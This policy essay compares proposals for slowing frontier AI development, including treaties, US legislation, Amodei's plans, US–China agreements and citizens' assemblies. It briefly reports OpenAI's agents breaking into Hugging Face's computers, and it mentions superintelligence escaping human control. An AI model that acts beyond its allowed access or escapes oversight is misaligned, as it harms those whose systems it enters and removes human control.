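Lifland and colleagues regard the limit on risk as the ideal, though it needs the most preparation. They give the example of a ceiling of 1% existential risk a month. A company that stayed at that ceiling for a year would run a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If the ceiling applied separately to six companies with independent risks, the total would be 1 − 0.99⁷², or just over half. A legislature that took this route would have to put some number into law and defend it.

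Outside auditors with extensive access to the companies would do most of the checking, and the government would develop its own tests of what models can do. The group warns that estimates of risk are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse the fourth option more easily than the others. A company covered by the rules would break American law if it refused to comply, but Moonshot would not, wherever it trained its models.

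How much time the United States could gain before a Chinese developer caught up depends partly on whether that developer slowed down too. If American companies halved their speed and Moonshot, three months behind, kept its own, Moonshot would catch up in six months. In that time the Americans would have made three months' worth of progress at their old speed, so the slowdown would have gained three months. If Moonshot also slowed down, as Lifland and colleagues expect, and fell to three-quarters of its present speed, it would take a year to catch up and the gain would be six months.

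The group thinks the US government could begin today with essentially no further preparation, and it favors moving to an international arrangement as soon as feasible. As Moonshot catches up with American companies, an American rule depends more on that arrangement.

### From one company to the world

Amodei starts smaller still, with Anthropic, which has committed itself to admitting outside evaluators. Amodei said in November that they had begun work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei doesn't insist on this order, and expects some steps to be much harder than others.

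The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and would report incidents. Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. Their inspections could begin without a law or treaty, which is a practical advantage over plans that require one first. But the evaluators would need a company or a government to let them in, and access granted voluntarily could be withdrawn.

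The November essay proposes legislation to deal with this. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier development more generally and set a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Under this limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is close to the rule in the sample sentence, but the delay is at most a third as long. The government could block risky training, so American companies that refused to comply would face a consequence.

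Amodei's plan relies on China's cooperation but would also restrict its access to AI technology. "Global pacing will require cooperation with China", he wrote in September, in a passage quoted in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). He also warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. His November essay again combined coordination on safety with "holding the line on export controls". The Commerce Department's new rule on remote access, which took effect that month, closely resembles his request.

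Amodei combines the two because he thinks slowing down for even a year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well. On the arithmetic above, American companies couldn't slow down for that long on their own without losing their lead. They would need chip controls to put China further behind, or China's agreement to slow down as well. If China were falling behind, it might also have more to gain from a joint slowdown, though it could just as well see the offer as a way to make its disadvantage permanent.

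### Beijing's reply

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay two days after it appeared. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interest. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, had already dismissed the essay in an editorial. Stan reports that the commerce ministry also criticised it. In Stan's summary, Beijing called the plan a Cold War script.

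Guo spoke about confrontation and neither accepted nor rejected the idea that developers should slow down. Other Chinese statements suggest some concern about safety. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Xi Jinping has also called for a global framework for governing AI, with the countries of the Global South, while presenting China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Pioneering open-source AI would be difficult to reconcile with a strict limit on frontier models, because a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

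Xi came somewhat closer to addressing the pace of AI development on 19 November, when he met Trump in Shenzhen and urged the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Both steps in Grace's 2022 example, in which China proposes a slowdown and the United States accepts, therefore look unlikely for now. Xi offered cooperation on safety, which could mean anything from sharing test results to a treaty, and Trump didn't sound interested in an offer to slow down.

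### What the two governments have agreed

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that American and Chinese officials had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that, before Xi's visit to Washington, economic officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats.

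The official text that followed is very short. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in its seventh item. That item commits the two countries to set up an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November 2026, and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

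The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses nearly the same words, except that it refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout, with the next exchange promised "by" November. The Chinese text doesn't use Trump's term, although the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

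On the five-blank form, the governments are the actors and setting up a channel is the act. The text names no office to answer the call, no date for the channel to open and no consequence for staying silent. It also does not define "incident". If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, the US government would have to decide whether that was serious enough to report. A hotline might stop the Chinese government from mistaking such an accident for an attack.

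Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) shows that Beijing welcomed the talks. Public reports don't make clear whether officials held the exchange promised for November, but the two presidents discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a similar agreement, but only about the use of nuclear weapons.

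BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This report warrants some caution because it comes from a news aggregator and gives no specific limit. Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, so they may have meant different things by it.

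Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the disagreements over AI chips and export controls as unresolved. The American rule against renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

These agreements most closely resemble the confidence-building that would open MIRI's plan and the start of Amodei's global coordination. Amodei praised the hotline. No middle power is a party to the agreements, and they place no duties on developers. The White House Accord does place duties on American companies, but it doesn't require them to slow down.

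### China as founder, latecomer or rival

| Plan | Who starts | Who must join | Who checks | What happens to those who refuse | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | The United States and China | Every country with many advanced chips, and ideally all others | International inspectors, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Loss of chips, then sanctions, then disruption of the project | Founding party |
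| Middle-power coalition | States with 20% of world output and population | Eventually both superpowers | A borrowed system, such as MIRI's | Trade limits, then economic isolation, then force | Target until it joins, like the United States |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | The US government | American frontier companies | Outside auditors and government testers | Penalties under American law | Later party |
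| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Anthropic | Companies in democracies, then other governments | Evaluators inside each company | Blocked training in the United States; no advanced chips for China | Rival to hold back, and later a partner |
| US–China agreement, September 2026 | Both governments | Nobody else | Nobody | Nothing | Equal party to talks |

The plans differ mainly on whether China is a founding party, a later one or a rival. China's role affects almost everything else in a plan, including the use of chip controls. MIRI would use these controls to protect a coalition that includes China, while Amodei would use them against China and also ask for its cooperation.

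The authors disagree partly because they fear different things. MIRI is willing to give up an American lead, since a lead is worth little if superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Amodei thinks that companies can build AI safely, and that an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI would be a disaster even if the technology worked as intended. On that view, a lead is worth protecting, and a treaty that gave it up might make things worse. Lifland and colleagues share MIRI's concern about existential risk, but they don't want to wait for Beijing before reducing it.

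The plans also rest on different factual assumptions, such as whether chip controls can keep China far enough behind for American companies to slow down safely. By Raschka's figures, Moonshot is about three months behind after four years of controls, which is discouraging for Amodei's plan. The new rule on rented computing is a stricter test, and Moonshot's next few releases should give some idea of how well the rule works.

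Another question is whether pressure makes Beijing less willing to cooperate. It agreed to the dialogue and the hotline only 11 days after condemning Amodei's essay, with the export controls still in place. So pressure didn't stop it from making small concessions. Letting inspectors into Chinese data centres would be a far larger one, and Beijing might well refuse that to a government that was also trying to cut off its chips.

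The clause in the sample sentence matches MIRI's position on this point, because nothing happens until China ratifies. To follow Lifland and colleagues instead, a drafter would remove China's State Council from the first version of the rule, have Congress bind only the six American companies, and invite Beijing to adopt the same rule later. To follow Amodei, the drafter would also shorten the nine months to 60 or 90 days and leave the chip controls in force while the invitation was open.

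## Checking who was left out of the decision

These plans include most of the parties because of what they can do. China is included because it can stop Moonshot, and Anthropic because it can delay its own training. But being able to act doesn't give either of them the right to decide for everyone else. Even if only one surgeon in a hospital can perform an operation, the patient still decides whether to have it.

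A call for restraint can easily confuse the people who should decide with the people who have to act. A campaign that tells Amodei and Zuckerberg to slow down also leaves them to choose how much and for how long. Bringing everyone affected into the decision could stall it. Nine states have kept the test-ban treaty out of force for 30 years, and a rule that needed every country's consent might never take effect. A drafter can let a broad group decide and a small group carry out the decision, but then has to explain why the small group would obey.

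### Objections to letting Amodei set the pace

Karpf responded to Amodei's September essay within five days. He accepts that Amodei's worry is genuine but thinks Anthropic's business comes first. The company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. It already did much of the testing that Amodei wanted governments to require, so the requirement would burden its rivals more. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its voluntary proposals whenever they interfere with its business.

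Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf thinks an evaluator who did similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply to join the company, and one who earned the same from the same funders would hardly be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. Low pay can't be the whole problem, because bank supervisors also earn less than bankers and some later go to work for banks. But the supervisors have legal authority, and Karpf wants the same for AI. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

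David Sacks criticizes Amodei's plans from the opposite side. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him calling the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies have shaped regulation to serve themselves. Sacks argues that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large company can absorb and a small one can't. A hypothetical cost of $10 million a year would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. If the duties began at $500 million in revenue, as California's heavier ones do, no company would pay more than 2%, though a start-up near the threshold might still hesitate to grow.

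In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wanted to. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks rejected both an approval process for new models and an antitrust exemption, which he said would let the companies "form a cartel". He thought that product liability and the market already disciplined them. The European Union will also rely more on liability from 9 December 2026, when its law will start treating stand-alone software as a product. An injured person will then be able to claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Liability works well when the injured people can sue and the company can pay. After a catastrophe, the injured may be unable to sue and the company unable to pay, and a court would normally hear the case only once the harm had happened.

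Sacks's advice also leaves the decision with the companies he accuses of capture. If Anthropic and OpenAI can choose whether to slow down, nobody else has a say. Karpf's position is more consistent, because he doesn't trust the companies to write the rules or to enforce them on themselves.

### What developers can say in reply

Developers know things that nobody else knows. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, according to an Axios report that VandeHei and Allen cite. No legislator could have found that out alone. This is a good reason to make developers give evidence before anybody sets a limit, but not to let them choose it. People who have spent years building a technology, and who own shares in the company that makes it, may also underestimate its risks.

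Amodei's better reply to the charge of self-interest is that he wants the law to bind Anthropic too. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", he wrote in November. In his September essay, he had noted that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting regulation, and added that society must have a say in how people use AI. He thinks slowing down would give the public more time to deliberate.

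A law can bind its author and still favour it, so the reply doesn't settle the matter. It helps to look at each rule separately. Compulsory audits place little burden on Anthropic, because it has already admitted outside evaluators. A rule that delays the use of new models in research burdens the leading developer more than its rivals, since it has the best model to withhold. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model for six weeks, without a law requiring it to.

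Anthropic's other voluntary step is smaller. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström scathingly compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest delay that Amodei wants Congress to impose. Anthropic could reasonably answer that it would lose ground to its rivals if it waited longer alone. But the gap shows how much the company's idea of a reasonable delay depends on who else has to accept it.

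Distrust of rules designed by companies crosses party lines. In the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*) called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In the conservative National Review, Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*) wrote that Amodei's proposals had been received coldly outside his company.

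### Landemore's citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary people to take part in the decision. She noticed that "We Must Act Now" mentions "society" only as the party that will benefit. Her essay ends by asking who "we" is.

In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a citizens' assembly independent of both the developers and national governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves for the hare only after losing confidence in the others. On this account, developers and governments need assurance more than force, and assurance requires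 inspections and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators hired by a company to judge it against its own thresholds won't convince a rival government, but Landemore and Tang think an assembly could.

The stag hunt matches the middle range of Grace's game. In the low range, a player races even if its rival holds back, so a witness would achieve less. An assembly could still help there by making the danger harder to dismiss.

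#### How members would be chosen

Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for choosing citizens by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). The usual method gives everyone in a population a roughly equal chance of selection. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes assemblies of 40 to 800 people, who are paid and often spend 40 hours or more on an issue. Members question experts and discuss the evidence with the help of facilitators.

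A worldwide lottery is harder because no one has a list of everybody on Earth. The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate first drew 100 places at random, giving densely populated areas more chances. Local organisations recruited candidates near each place, and the organisers made the final selection so that the group resembled the world's population. An assembly of 100 on AI, chosen in proportion to population, would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which together could stop the supply of new chips, would probably have no members. Proportional selection is fair to the people affected, but the US government could easily ignore an assembly with four American members.

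#### What it would decide

The September essay is about the pace of frontier AI. A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a wider agenda and a process with three stages:

1. AI companies ask people around the world, through their chatbots, what they want AI to do, what it must never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months.
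2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies debate the main issues in person and online, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then approves, amends or replaces the text. The United Nations would be the natural convener.

The companies can reach far more people than any government, since ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February. But the first stage would depend on the companies that the constitution might restrain, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that the later essay requires. Landemore admits that AI models are not neutral summarisers. She cites The Economist, which compared 25 models with surveys in 88 countries and found that some models' answers reflected more secular or individualist values than those of any society on Earth. She relies on the later stages to correct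 this bias.

Several companies have tried parts of the process. In 2022 Meta held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. That model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But consulting the public was voluntary, and Anthropic was free to stop. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, written by a small internal team with input from a few outsiders and from the model itself.

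#### Who would have to obey

The constitution would have no legal enforcer. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip arrangements. Some government would have to impose those penalties, and those that could are mostly the United States and its allies. A norm that takes decades to gain influence may also be too slow for a race in which the nearest rival is about three months behind.

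A national body could more easily be given legal authority. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes an American council of 100 representative people, serving two-year terms, who would select three constitutions for AI from a pool of candidates. Congress could make the council's choices legally binding. One weakness is that experts from government and industry would compile the members' training materials, and frontier developers would supply some of the candidate constitutions.

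Speed is less of a problem if the assembly meets early. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that citizens agree in advance on limits for officials. Officials could then act quickly in an emergency, and an assembly would judge afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. For example, citizens might decide this year what evidence would justify halting a training run, and a regulator could then order a halt within an hour when that evidence appeared.

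### What governments did with earlier assemblies

Landemore cites two assemblies, one in Ireland and one in France, as proof that the method works. Their results differ a good deal, and neither assembly closely resembles a global one on AI.

| Assembly | Members chosen by lot | What they recommended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, climate, 2017 | 99 | 13 measures, each with at least 80% support | A parliamentary committee took them up, and the government published a climate plan in 2019 |
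| France, climate, 2019–20 | 150 | 149 measures | President Macron rejected three at once; parliament passed a weaker law in 2021 |
| Global Assembly, climate, 2021 | 100 | A declaration for the COP26 climate summit | No government had to respond |
| Belgium, AI, 2024 | 60 | Nine messages on EU policy | Belgium received them while it chaired the EU Council, after negotiators had agreed the AI Act |

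Macron had promised to pass on the French proposals "without filter". When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. The Irish assembly had its greatest success on a different subject, abortion. It recommended liberalising the law, and the voters, who had the legal power to change the constitution, did so in a 2018 referendum with about two-thirds in favour.

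The Belgian panel is the closest example to AI restraint, but it met too late to affect the main law. Timing and a duty to reply seem to matter at least as much as the quality of the discussion. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a series of essays from a 2025 workshop, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online consultation can attract many people but give them no influence unless an institution has committed to using the results. Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, but its first subject was again climate.

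*AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the emphasis on random selection and argues for studying lasting groups of citizens instead. The French case supports this. After the 150 members went home, they could complain about the government but had little means of punishing it, unlike a union or party, which would still exist at the next election.

### Countries without a frontier developer

In Tech Policy Press, James Görgen makes a similar complaint on behalf of countries. He argues that AI will displace workers everywhere, particularly in countries that export the services AI agents are learning to perform. Those countries also supply data, energy and minerals, while the profits go to companies in two countries. He describes American AI governance as a set of company blueprints and presidential orders, with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote".

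Restraint can also burden those left out of the decision. Brazil and Indonesia, for example, had no vote on the American rule from November that requires licences for advanced chips sent to them.

Both joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and 28 other countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The other founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). WAICO is an independent organisation outside the United Nations system, with its headquarters in Shanghai.

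WAICO's founding agreement commits it to promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair, leading to "healthy and orderly development". Xinhua's account includes no power to inspect a developer, limit a training run or punish a member. China has separately promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. These commitments are about spreading AI and its benefits, so WAICO does not deal with restraint, at least so far. The words "safe" and "orderly" leave room for it to do so later. But the United States is not a member, and the four Chinese companies among the ten in the sample sentence already answer to Beijing.

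UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed WAICO. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he says that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table. Twenty-nine of the UN's 193 members founded WAICO. A seat for a government may not give its citizens a say, since China and Laos, for example, are one-party states.

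Countries outside both camps have also made proposals. VandeHei and Allen report that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. Almost any government could sign on to that principle, but governments would find it harder to agree on which training runs violate it.

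### Why a majority in a poll is not an actor

Polls seem to offer a quick way to find out what people want. Majorities in the United States and Britain told pollsters in 2025 that they favoured caution:

| Poll | Sample | Question in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law ban developing AI that is smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
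| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or should AI develop as fast as possible? | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

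Campaigners commissioned the first and last of these. They also predate the incidents and resignations of 2026. Support may now be higher, since Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that demand for regulation has surged in recent months.

The wording of a poll question can make a large difference to the result. In April 2023 YouGov told more than 20,000 American adults that over 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter, then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% said they did. That month the research group Rethink Priorities put a more neutral question to about 2,400 American adults and estimated support at 51%. Both are majorities, but a politician could treat the first as a mandate and the second as evidence that the public is divided.

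The questions in the table also leave out most of the five blanks. Only Gallup's question mentions the government, and a respondent who chose rules might have meant a safety test, a tax or a treaty with China. Frazier considers it an open question which body the public wants to regulate AI.

Even a perfect poll question would not give the majority a way to act. A pollster adds up answers that people gave separately, and the 64% of Americans in that majority have no procedure for instructing anyone, which is what Collins means by an unorganised group. They can vote, but they choose candidates for many other reasons too. If a voter wants AI to slow down but cares more about the price of housing, a member of Congress can safely ignore the first wish. Companies that would lose money from a rule care about it every day and employ people to argue against it. *Extinction risk is not the right first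 sentence* mentions a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and notes that only one side was organised each time.

Public support has not been enough to get AI rules through Congress, even when company heads also asked for them. Congress had passed none eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the CEOs' warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington.

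A majority can act as a group when it has a procedure for doing so. The United States has no national referendum, but Californians can put a law on the ballot by collecting enough signatures, and the result binds companies that operate there. "The voters of California" can therefore fill the first blank on the form, but "the American public" can't. Californians could regulate Anthropic and OpenAI but not Moonshot's laboratories in China, and people in the other 49 states would have no vote.

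### Three checks on the sample sentence

In the current version, Congress and China's State Council impose the nine-month rule on ten companies. Before anyone adopts it, a drafter should check who would bear the burden, who had a say in the decision and who could reverse it.

The companies' loss would be the most visible, since their research would slow down. Other people would lose too, including patients waiting for a treatment that AI might have found sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Some workers would gain, because they would have longer to prepare for AI that can do their jobs. A drafter can't measure all this precisely but can at least list who would gain and who would lose, and look for ways to compensate those who lose.

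Americans would have a say through Congress, but Chinese citizens don't elect the State Council, and everyone else would have no say. The drafter could ask an assembly for recommendations before the rule took effect and require both governments to answer them, but the missing groups don't each need a veto.

Either government could undo the rule by withdrawing, but people elsewhere could not, even if it was harming them. A rule can also last longer than it should if the companies it protects, or the officials who enforce it, come to depend on it. If the rule has an expiry date, somebody has to defend it again to keep it. The drafter should also check whether the effects of doing nothing could be undone. A government can lift a delay after nine months, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and a superintelligence that escaped human control might be impossible to stop.

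With these changes, the sample sentence gains two clauses:

"Before the rule takes effect, an assembly of 200 people chosen by lot from the United States, China and at least 20 other countries must publish its recommendations, and both governments must reply in writing within 60 days. The rule expires after two years unless the assembly reviews it and both governments then renew it."

The assembly can't block the rule, so a hostile government could reply politely and change nothing. A veto would protect outsiders better, but it would make Washington and Beijing much less likely to sign. The drafter also has to decide who would run the lottery in China, and work out whether assembly members chosen there could safely criticise their own government.
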